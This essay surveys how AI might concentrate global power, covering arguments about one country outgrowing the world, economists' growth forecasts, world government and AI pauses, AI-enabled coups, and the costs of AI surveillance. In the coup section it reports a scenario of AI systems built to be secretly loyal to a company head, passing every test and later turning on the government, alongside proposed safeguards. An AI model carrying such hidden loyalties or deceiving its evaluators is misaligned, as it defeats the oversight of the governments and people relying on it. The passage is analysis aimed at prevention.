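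A government could try to stop its country's technology from spreading abroad, but its own companies would resist. When an American company sells advanced technology to a foreign one, both profit, and the buyer's country learns some of how to make it. This reduces America's future share of world output, but the seller has no reason to care. To prevent it, the government would have to ban many profitable sales, which would make the country poorer in the short run. American AI companies might lose their foreign customers to Chinese competitors. Many Americans would also object to shutting out friendly democracies in order to dominate them.

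Davidson's main reason to expect diffusion is that AI can supply plenty of thought but needs workers, machines and raw materials to make anything, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services wherever the factories are. In Germany, for instance, American AI might teach human workers to build robots with existing machines, and those robots would build the next generation there. As this happened in many countries at once, each new generation of robots would be as widely spread as the last.

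The owners of the AI might still take most of the profit. A single American company could charge German manufacturers a monopoly price, but competition between several companies would leave more of the gains in Germany. American companies might also buy up foreign factories over time, or instruct their AI not to help anyone copy the technology. Davidson leaves these possibilities open.

Current American policy only partly fits the strategy Davidson describes. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest, and says that the Trump administration is laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI. It mentions faster innovation, new infrastructure and deregulation, which could increase American output without preventing anyone from copying American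 technology. Export controls on AI chips come closer to Davidson's strategy.

### Whether copying would keep up

Readers who replied to Davidson thought he overestimated how much the leader's technology would spread to other countries. One argued that people would still copy at human speed, even if AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster than normal. Foreign engineers would need months or years to take a new product apart, understand it and set up production, and by then the product would be obsolete. Secrets would also leak less, because AI systems in a data centre would do the research, leaving spies few humans to recruit.

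Davidson replied that foreign engineers would have AI too, bought from American or Chinese companies, and that copying should speed up at least as much as invention because people copying a technology start with more clues than its inventors did. He agreed that spying would become harder, but thought most technology spreads through sales and publications.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an AI race between two countries in which diffusion closes a fixed fraction of the follower's capability gap each month. Suppose, more simply than in the paper, that the leader gains 10 points of capability a month, the follower gains 8 through its own research, and diffusion closes a tenth of the gap. The gap settles at 20 points, because diffusion then closes two points a month, which offsets the leader's two-point advantage in research. If AI makes research ten times faster in both countries but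 doesn't speed up diffusion, the gap grows to 200 points. If diffusion also becomes ten times faster, the gap stays at 20.

Davidson conceded that in a very fast intelligence explosion, German companies using Chinese AI might be unable to overcome a six-month lead. But software improvements must slow down at some point, and he expected other countries to have roughly equal AI soon afterwards. If robots and factories took years to multiply, those countries would still have time to catch up. The reader expected the leader to have more than half of the world's useful industrial capacity before they caught up. Nobody has built a self-reproducing robot economy, so there is little evidence about whether Davidson or the reader is right.

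The same reader doubted that it would matter where the robots were. European companies built mines, railways and plantations in Africa and India, but the people living there did not gain control of them. Davidson answered that a government can tax whatever is made on its territory. Colonised peoples had lost that power, usually by conquest, so the comparison fits best if the leading country is also strong enough militarily to overrule foreign governments.

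### The precedent set by a winning bloc

Davidson's last objection is that people might refuse to join a bloc formed to outgrow everyone else if they foresaw that a smaller group within it could later outgrow them. Imagine 100 people who each control 1% of world output. If 51 of them formed a trading bloc and outgrew the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on.

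He gives several reasons why they might join anyway. People who stage coups take a similar risk, because they show others that a government can be overthrown. The members might also use AI to make binding promises not to split. He finds two other replies more persuasive. A bloc united by an ideology, such as democracy, might have no comparable cause for a smaller group to form around. And if the winner were a single country, its government could stop half of the economy from breaking away.

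Davidson concludes that the United States or China probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion, which he is unsure either would make. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls in order to outgrow authoritarian countries, though China could lead a bloc of its own. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also make the effort, since it could use obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy, and would not have to give way to exporters or voters. In that case, the country best able to outgrow the world would already be authoritarian.

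### Resources in space

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth. A country that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than all the others combined. Davidson considers whether a temporary lead would be enough to claim it. If countries took resources in space in proportion to their economies, one with 60% of world output would get 60% of them and be no more dominant than before. It could get much more if it arrived first and could keep others out. Other countries would have good reason to prevent this, unless the leader could convince them that it would respect their sovereignty.

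Even dividing space resources in proportion to economic output could make a lead permanent. Suppose one country produces 90% of world output because it has better technology. Once technology approaches its physical limits, other countries can catch up and its share shrinks. But if it has already taken 90% of the solar system's resources, it keeps its advantage even after everyone has the same technology. Space therefore matters more for prolonging dominance than for gaining it. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space, but a country that dominant might ignore it.

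### A single company

Davidson also asks whether one company could outgrow the world. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, perhaps because it automated its research before anyone else and then bought most of the world's AI chips. A company could control diffusion more easily than a country could, because its managers can refuse a sale.

The company would lack physical capital, such as factories, machines and buildings. Davidson puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion, far more than any company could buy. He supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of it and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. To overtake everyone else, its capital would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion after nine months. He had estimated that capital would double about once a year just after AGI, which would turn the $1 trillion into only about $1.7 trillion. He later decided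 that the relevant AI was the more capable kind that would exist at the end of an intelligence explosion in software. This made the scenario more plausible to him, but he still thinks it unlikely. The company's own government would also have strong reasons to step in.

### Economists who expect no great acceleration

Most economists do not expect growth of the kind that Davidson describes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey of 69 leading economists, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast for American economic growth in 2050 was 2.5% a year. They gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI by 2030 could run companies as well as very good chief executives and robots could do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median forecast for growth in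 2050 was 3.5%, with an 80% chance that growth would be between 1% and 7%.

A small lead in growth would not let a country outgrow the rest of the world soon. If the United States grew by 3.5% a year and the rest of the world by 2.5%, the US share of world output would take about 113 years to rise from a quarter to a half. If it grew by 7%, this would take about 26 years, provided other countries neither copied its technology nor grew faster.

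The economists pointed out that earlier technologies, such as electricity and personal computers, took decades to raise productivity, and that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. Some doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10%, since none ever has.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives a more formal reason to expect slow acceleration. It treats production as a set of tasks that are all essential, so the scarcest task limits total output. In one version of the formula, total output is 1 divided by the sum of 1/Y for every task, where Y is the amount of that task done. With ten tasks at 10 units each, total output is 1. If machines could do five of the tasks in unlimited quantities, output would only double. With nine automated, it would be 10, and it would become unlimited only when the tenth was automated too.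 People whose tasks had been automated could move to the remaining ones and raise output further, but those tasks would still limit it. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

When Jones and Tonetti base their model on how automation has affected American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they assume that AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite around 2060. They warn that the numbers are preliminary. They also cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply by Aghion and Bunel that puts the figure at 0.7.

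Other recent models allow a much faster explosion. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models two kinds of feedback: discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if together they outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced infinite growth within six years. In the model, bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough.

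Evidence from AI research is more limited. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill of whether growth in AI research labour would outweigh diminishing returns after full automation. A value above 1 means that progress would accelerate, and their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. If those values held and nothing else became scarce, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. The paper adds that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to start an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists possible shortages, including computing power for experiments, training data, and human researchers with the judgement to choose good problems. Even without these shortages, better software would not immediately produce more steel or robots.

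Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the last human tasks would take to automate. Full AGI, together with capable robots, could do all of them, so human labour would no longer limit growth. A country whose AI did only 95% of tasks might be much richer than its rivals without its lead growing at an accelerating rate.

The country that invents advanced AI might not gain the most from it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes Ding's argument that past shifts between great powers favoured the country best able to spread a new technology through its economy, which was not always the country that invented it. People who expect faster change reply that superintelligence could solve the problems of its own adoption, so history may be a poor guide.

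### Concentration without fast growth

A few companies could come to dominate the world economy even if it did not grow. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how this might happen in a worst-case scenario that he considers possible but not likely. He makes the argument in words, without an equation like Davidson's.

The process begins when governments that want growth and fear falling behind their rivals exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help finance them, and limit competition among them. Because the technology matters to national security, the companies gradually merge with the military and intelligence services. The AI companies use their cheap capital to buy energy suppliers, chip makers and other businesses. Companies that remain independent dismiss their staff and reorganise around AI, after which the AI companies can raise prices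 and take most of the profit. Carvalho calls the result an "AI black hole", located mainly in the United States and China.

The American part of this complex could then put pressure on other countries by withdrawing its AI, which would affect them like a strike by a large part of their workforce. Foreign governments would have less money to respond with, because they would lose income tax as AI replaced workers, and the AI companies could avoid corporate tax by booking their profits in tax havens. Davidson's point that Germany could tax robots built on its soil is weaker if most of the profit is booked elsewhere.

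Unlike Davidson, Carvalho thinks world output might shrink in such a scenario. Rich owners could use robots to supply themselves directly, and most other people would have little to spend. People might also stop learning skills at which AI would beat them. Owners with a large share of a shrinking economy could still have great power over everyone else.

Carvalho says the danger would be much smaller if advanced AI were cheap to develop and run. Every country could then have its own, and a threat to withdraw American AI would be much less effective. He thought cheap AI more likely after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Profits might still go to a few large companies that sold applications built on the cheap models, as they went to Google and Amazon in the internet economy. Without some further step, his scenario also ends with rival American and Chinese spheres rather than a single world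 power.

### Power over people in other countries

A country can outgrow another without making it poorer. In the worked example, the smaller economy's share falls from 40% to 2% while its output almost triples. People there could be richer than before and still live under their own laws if the dominant country had no interest in governing them.

If the leading country wanted something from other countries, it could threaten to stop selling them AI, medicines or machine parts. Such threats work best on a government that depends on the supplier and is asked for something specific, such as closing a laboratory or granting mining rights. They work less well when the demand threatens the government's survival. The United States has restricted trade with Cuba and North Korea for decades without removing either regime.

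Another of Davidson's readers pointed out that wealth does not overcome nuclear deterrence either. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either country. Davidson agreed that he should have discussed this, but replied that an enormous economic lead would also bring a technological lead, which would probably allow the country to disarm its rivals at some point. Economic dominance would then be a slower route to military superiority, and rivals would have more time to anticipate it.

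A rich country could also buy influence over foreign officials, newspapers and political parties, and so gain some authority over people who could not vote its government out. Like a military victor, it would still need local governments to enforce most of its orders.

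## World government by agreement, and capture by a few people

National governments might create a world body by treaty to prevent a catastrophe, and give it elections, courts and a limited mandate. The treaty would commit them to helping it from the start. A faction might then capture the body years later, without anyone having to win a war or an AI race.

### Caplan's warning

Bryan Caplan describes this danger in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He thinks major steps towards world government will happen democratically or not at all. A country with a breakthrough in AI might try to subdue the others, but he finds it highly implausible that it could keep the breakthrough to itself for long enough. He considers peaceful unification more likely. The countries of western and central Europe fought one another for centuries, then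 gave up much of their sovereignty to the European Union without being conquered. Other regions might respond by forming trading blocs, which might become political unions and, over several centuries, merge.

Fear of shared dangers could speed this up. Caplan gives the example of environmental problems. Governments that gave up on negotiating a separate treaty for each problem might sign a single treaty covering all of them, and put economic pressure on countries that stayed out. Environmental policy affects most of the economy, so an agency that could enforce it would end up making many of the decisions that national governments make now. A world AI agency might expand in a similar way, since control over large data centres would give it influence over electricity supply, chip exports and military research.

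Caplan thinks there is at least a modest probability that a democratic world government would become totalitarian, though he says little about how. Like Bostrom, he worries mainly that a world regime would have no freer neighbours. He also thinks the risk of totalitarianism rises whenever a large movement believes that only great sacrifices can avert a grave danger. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he warned that people who turn to world government to handle global catastrophic risks could be preparing the way for a greater threat. He accepts that a small risk of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil if humanity were doomed without decisive action, but he thinks people have often been too quick to believe that it is. He gives the example of twentieth-century countries that waged "total war" on poverty and often starved, while those that did nothing in particular about it often grew rich.

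In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government*, the legal scholar Ilya Somin (2017), who supports globalisation, opposes world government. He worries that people would lose any chance to emigrate, and that voters would know even less about a world government than about their national one, making it harder to hold to account.

Bostrom told Caplan in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Which of them is right depends largely on how likely conquest is. If a country that led in AI could conquer the rest, a democratic world government that prevented this might reduce the risk of tyranny. If Caplan is right that no country could keep its lead long enough to do so, the world government would be the main danger.

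### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom explains why governments might still want a world government. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball because they require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. If a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough to build one, no government could have kept the method secret for long or removed the materials from circulation.

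The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, or reliably cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting more than a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

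If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and could easily do so, the world would have about 8,000 such people. Punishing them afterwards would be no use, so the police would have to stop almost all of them beforehand. Bostrom imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it detects something suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

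Policing within each country would not be enough if some governments refused to do it. A state might reject the surveillance because its constitution protected privacy, and one of its citizens might then release a disease that killed billions of people elsewhere. A world body would need the power to overrule that state. Bostrom argues only for the power to prevent the very worst outcomes, but his argument does not require the body to be democratic. He notes that a dominant superpower able to impose emergency measures on everyone else would, in theory, work just as well.

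Bostrom also warns that better surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured it, the regime might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live.

Governments could try to avoid these dangers by waiting until a black ball appeared, but Bostrom doubts that they would have time. Governments feared nuclear war throughout the Cold War and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars by scrapping most of their weapons, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A universal surveillance system would take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. Governments could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who later wanted to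 use it.

To reduce that risk, the designers could require permission from several independent parties to operate the system, and show officials only the information they needed. Bostrom adds that a careful project in a calm period might even make tyranny less likely, if it took the place of a cruder one that governments would otherwise start in a crisis. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

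### Whether an AI pause would need a world police state

Governments might also create a world body to restrict AI itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would halt dangerous advances in AI but leave today's safe applications available. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence a threat to human survival.

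In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that a global police state may be the only way to sustain a pause for more than a few decades. Any country that broke the pause might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments have not managed to eliminate tax havens, even though a country gains much less by being one.

His other reason is that AI becomes cheaper to train. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945, and by one estimate, better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given result in computer vision about every nine months. If both trends continued for ten years, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $6,000. Many people could then afford to break the ban. To stop them, the authorities would have to watch ordinary computers and suppress the publication of research.

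Barnett also suspects that a short pause could become a long one. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany suspended some nuclear power for three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent phase-out. Barnett gave a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) uses his argument to oppose a pause, on the grounds that enforcing one would make permanent global tyranny too likely.

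One reader replied that people and states would almost certainly abandon a pause before they accepted totalitarianism. If so, Barnett's argument is a good reason to expect an indefinite pause to fail, but a weaker reason to expect it to produce a tyranny. Barnett answered that totalitarian government has been far from rare, citing Germany, the Soviet Union and China, and that human societies have tended to organise on an ever larger scale.

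Supporters of a ban say it would not have to intrude on most people's lives if it started soon. *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that governments already ban chemical weapons, and that the most advanced AI requires enormous numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. An article in *Persuasion* argues that governments could monitor and enforce a ban because this industrial process is so large.

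These supporters partly accept Barnett's point about costs. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* says that people might be able to do significant AI research on a laptop in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving. It proposes stopping these improvements too. This would affect chip designers and AI researchers much more than the general public, but inspectors would have to decide which mathematics and software were too dangerous to study. Another page on the same site, *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, says that the ban would have to be strictly enforced against countries that tried to go ahead.

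A longer pause would therefore require a more powerful world body. *Deconfusing Pauses* suggests that a moratorium could be fairly weak at first, but would later need much stronger enforcement than international law now allows, against private groups as well as states. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments may be losing their ability to restrain AI, and recommends cheap measures now that would let them restrain it later. A pause of a few years might need inspectors only at data centres and chip factories. Matthew Barnett's police state is harder to dismiss for a pause of fifty years, unless governments stopped progress in chips and algorithms almost completely.

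### The first AGI project as a world government

A world government could also grow out of an AI project without anyone founding one. MacAskill and Hadshar explain how in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). The first project to build AGI would have to decide what its AI should obey. It would probably write a constitution for the AI and let its own governing board settle unclear cases and make amendments. The board would then control the AI and every later system the AI helped to build. If an intelligence explosion gave the project a decisive strategic advantage, the board could decide what happened to the rest of the world. The board could give power away, for example by publishing the model, but nobody could force it to.

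MacAskill and Hadshar would prefer a government to lead the project, because a company might build its AI to obey the chief executive, or the chief executive might outwit the board. They accept that a government project could concentrate power even more, because governments face fewer checks than companies do. A reader objected that officials could also set the AI to serve themselves, and that no democracy has been tested when its leaders could seize so much power so quickly. He wanted people to train AI on many small computers with many different owners.

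They next propose that several democracies run the project together, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. They name the United States, Canada, Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia as the most likely members. They don't recommend including every country, partly because the United States would not give up that much power and might go ahead alone. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the likely member countries.

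These eight countries have about 750 million people, or 9% of the world's population. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that moving from one ruler to a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million, while including all of humanity would multiply it again by only ten or so. Their argument concerns the diversity of moral views among those in charge. The coalition's rule would still be authoritarian for the other 91%, because they could not vote it out.

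MacAskill and Hadshar answer that the coalition should give outsiders large benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty. This would also give outsiders less reason to steal the model or attack the project. But the assurances would be hard to make credible, since nobody could punish a coalition with superintelligence for breaking them.

Each country in the coalition would have a fixed share of the votes. If each country had one vote, around 100 small states would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If each person had one vote, a country could take control by creating digital citizens or using artificial wombs to have more children. Fixed shares would prevent this but could become very unfair as populations changed. A reader pointed out that factions inside a democracy could use the same methods to win national elections.

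The whole arrangement would also expire after a set number of years, when its members would have to negotiate a new one. The precedent is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, which began under interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973. Its members could safely wait because controlling a satellite network did not allow anyone to rule the others. A majority that controlled superintelligence might refuse to renegotiate.

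MacAskill and Hadshar hold these views weakly. They argue only that the chance of a world government makes each feature more desirable, not that governments should adopt that feature all things considered.

### How much safety several leaders provide

A model in a footnote to Forethought's note shows why several governments might be safer than one. Suppose that at any time the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian aims. If one leader controls the project, there is a 20% chance of an attempt to make it autocratic. If n leaders would all have to cooperate, and their aims are independent, the chance is 0.2^n, which is 0.16% for four leaders.

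All four leaders are much more likely to be authoritarian if their aims are correlated. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some common influence, such as a war or an international political movement, gives all of them the same aims. Each leader still has a 20% chance of being authoritarian, but the chance that all four are authoritarian is now 10% of 20% plus 90% of 0.16%, which comes to 2.1%. This is about 13 times the 0.16% chance when their aims are independent.

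| Leaders who must cooperate | Independent aims | 10% chance of a common influence | 50% chance of a common influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.6% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 2.0% | 10.0% |

Each additional leader makes the coalition five times safer if the leaders' aims are independent, but leaders beyond the fourth add almost no safety if they share a common influence. One of MacAskill and Hadshar's readers thought such an influence quite likely, because people often agree more with foreigners who share their ideology than with compatriots who don't. The same movement could win elections in several member countries at once. The reader wanted a system that could survive as many simultaneous failures as possible.

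The chance depends on how many leaders would have to cooperate, and that may be far fewer than all the members' leaders. If the United States had more than half of the votes in an eight-country project, one leader would be enough, and the chance would return to 20%. The same would be true if all the data centres were on American soil and the American army could occupy them.

The risk also grows with time. If the leaders changed every five years, a century would have 20 sets of them. With four independent leaders, the chance that at least one set would be all authoritarian is about 3%. With a 10% chance of a common influence each time, it is about 35%. These figures are only illustrations, since the 20% is a guess and a leader who wanted to seize power might fail. Still, a coalition that is fairly safe for the few years of an AI project may be a poor permanent government for the world.

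### How a few people could take over

Many attempts to seize power have failed because soldiers, officials or workers refused to cooperate. In 1920 a group of German officers and politicians occupied Berlin, but civil servants refused to work for them, a general strike stopped the city, and the group gave up within days. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases, as Bostrom notes. The coup collapsed after three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

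AI could remove this check. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, April 2025) describes three ways this might happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obeyed him personally. The head of an AI company could build systems that were secretly loyal to him, which would pass every test and then turn on the government after the army had installed them. Or a small group in charge of a project could keep its best systems for itself and use them for planning, persuasion and cyberattacks until nobody could stop the group.

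The paper proposes that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, check them for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the best ones. It also proposes that governments set rules for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. If one supplier's robots joined a coup, robots from another could resist it, as loyal regiments have resisted mutinous ones.

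Most of these safeguards require someone outside the group who has the access to notice a plot and the power to act on it. Legislators and courts could fill this role if they had capable AI of their own. Oversight would be much harder in a secret military project, where only a few people would know what the systems could do. The safeguards would also have to be in place early, because a president with an obedient robot army could ignore a new law.

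### From one government to the whole world

Seizing one government would not give a group control of the world. A group that took over the United States would still have to gain military or economic dominance over more than 190 other countries, just as any other American government would.

Plotters could seize power in several countries more easily if those countries bought their military AI from the same company. If the company's systems were secretly loyal to the plotters, they could help overthrow several governments at once. Countries with independent suppliers would be safer, though most countries could not afford to develop their own military AI.

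The gap would almost disappear if a world body with overwhelming force already existed, because a few people could then gain control of the whole world by capturing one institution. How much power they gained from capturing a world body would depend on the powers governments had given it. They would gain little from an inspectorate that could only visit data centres and publish reports, but almost total power from a body that controlled the only superintelligence and the only large army.

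### The international bodies of 2026

The AI agreements of September 2026 created no such institution. On September 29 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). No foreign government is a party to it. Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026) reports that Trump chose Jay Clayton on October 4 to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", but this is an American office.

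The United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments use different names for the talks. Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The announced arrangement does not include inspections or penalties. It might help prevent a war that neither side wants, but it gives no one authority over either country's AI projects.

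The United Nations Security Council is formally the strongest world body, since it can order sanctions or the use of force. The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, are permanent members and can veto any such order, so the Council cannot compel either of them. The European Union can enforce its AI Act against companies that do business in Europe, including by fining them, but the act exempts military uses. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the Union has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

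Governments guard their sovereignty partly because they cannot trust one another to keep an agreement. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled atomic energy. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted it to disarm first, and refused to give up its own veto over punishments for violators. Neither country would risk being the only one to comply, and the plan failed.

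States have accepted limits when they received something in return and kept most of their independence. A speaker in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* describes the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as this kind of bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in exchange for access to nuclear power, while countries that already had the weapons kept them. Inspectors check civilian nuclear sites, but they could not stop North Korea from leaving the treaty in 2003 and testing a bomb three years later. An AI treaty on this model would fall far short of world government, and would probably leave the strongest countries with the most freedom.

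Governments also have economic reasons to refuse. On the day of the White House accord, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. Leaders who expect AI to bring growth and military strength would need strong evidence of danger before letting foreigners decide how much AI their country could have.

A disaster could provide that evidence. Bostrom expects that people would accept very harsh measures after the destruction of a few great cities. Governments writing the rules at that point would be frightened and in a hurry, and might give a new world body far more power, with fewer limits on its use, than they would in calmer times.

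## How AI surveillance and enforcement work, and what they have achieved

A power that dominated the world by war, growth or treaty would still have to get billions of people to obey it. Its officials or machines would have to collect information about people, identify them, detect or predict disobedience, decide how to respond, and then impose a penalty or use force. AI makes the middle three steps much cheaper, but collection and enforcement still depend mostly on equipment and people.

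### The stages of control

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) relies on audits, news investigations, leaked screenshots and official statements to trace six AI systems from conception to current use: police number-plate cameras in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain, a welfare-fraud detector in Amsterdam, an Israeli targeting system, a Chinese police platform and the Moscow metro's face-payment system.

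Collecting information takes cameras, microphones, phones and networks, which somebody has to buy, install, power and repair. AI reduces the expense mainly by getting more out of existing records. In Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, the police platform combines biometric data with medical records, utility use, locations, phone messages and databases of second-hand cars. The American company Flock Safety has cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Many of its customers are businesses and homeowners' associations that share their recordings with the police, who gain a network they did not have to build. Where people have no electricity or mobile phones, there is much less information to collect.

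Software identifies people by matching a face, a voice or a number plate with a record. It can search millions of photographs in seconds, but the government first needs a register that links faces to names. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2018 contract in which a police department in China's Heilongjiang province ordered a facial-recognition system that would cover at least 30 million people. The facial-recognition system in Moscow's metro draws on passport records, among others. By 2022 the police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests, and many former protesters reported that officers had arrested them before large holidays, when no protest had yet taken place.

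Detecting dissent in what people say and write used to take a huge amount of labour. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989 for a country of 16 million people, as well as many informers. At the same ratio, a world government would need about 47 million full-time staff. Language models can now read and sort almost any amount of text, but they cannot replace informers at meetings where nobody has a phone.

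Software can also decide whom to detain or attack, or a person may have so little time to review its choice that the decision is effectively automatic. Sania and colleagues cite investigative reports on Lavender, which the Israeli army used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. According to those reports, Lavender had an error rate of about 10%, and analysts spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the target was a man. The army says its analysts verify that targets meet the criteria of international law. In Xinjiang, the cameras use advanced AI, but simple fixed rules determine whom the police detain. A government willing to imprison innocent people can make these decisions with little effort and without good AI.

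Governments can use computers to impose some penalties at almost no cost, such as freezing a bank account or refusing a train ticket. During the covid pandemic, China's Health Code system gave people a green, yellow or red status that could determine whether they were free to travel, enter public places or leave home. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes how officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red in 2022 to stop them from travelling to a protest over a banking scandal. Such penalties work only on people whose daily activities require automated approval, so they would have little effect on a farmer who grows his own food and pays in cash.

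A regime needs officers or machines to arrest people. In 2016 Dallas police killed a gunman with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot. Drones can follow people, warn them through loudspeakers and drop tear gas. But to search a flat, or bring an unwilling person to a cell unharmed, a machine would need hands and judgement close to a police officer's. It is technically easier to kill someone from the air than to arrest him, so autonomous force would at first be most useful to a regime willing to rule by terror. Such machines would not refuse orders, which is also why they matter for coups, but they would need factories, charging points and repair crews wherever the regime wanted to use them.

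Sania and colleagues found that democracies and autocracies ran more similar systems than they had expected, with shared features such as merged databases, legal exemptions for the police and safeguards that officers ignored. They concluded that authoritarian uses do not depend on very capable AI. Amsterdam scrapped its fraud detector after audits found bias, but the Chinese and Russian systems, the American cameras and the British vans are all still expanding. The researchers chose their six cases partly because enough public information about them existed in English, so the comparison cannot show how often such tools lead to repression. They left the question of which features might prevent repression for later work.

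### The cost of listening to everyone

People speak about 16,000 words a day, or about 21,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. If all 8.2 billion people in the world carried microphones, their speech would come to about 172 trillion tokens a day. In October 2024, a model about as good as GPT-3.5, which ran the first version of ChatGPT, could process a million tokens for $0.07. At that price, analysing everything that anyone said would cost about $12 million a day. That is $4.4 billion a year, or about 54 cents per person.

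GPT-3.5 was weak by today's standards and would miss much that depends on irony or context. If a better model cost a hundred times as much, the annual bill would rise to $440 billion. But a regime could have the cheap model read everything and pass only the most suspicious 1% to the expensive one, which would add only $4.4 billion.

The other stages would cost far more. In the table below, the figures for equipment and officers are round numbers chosen only for illustration.

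| Expense | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing speech | $0.07 per million tokens | $4.4 billion |
| Microphones, data connections and storage | $20 per person | $164 billion |
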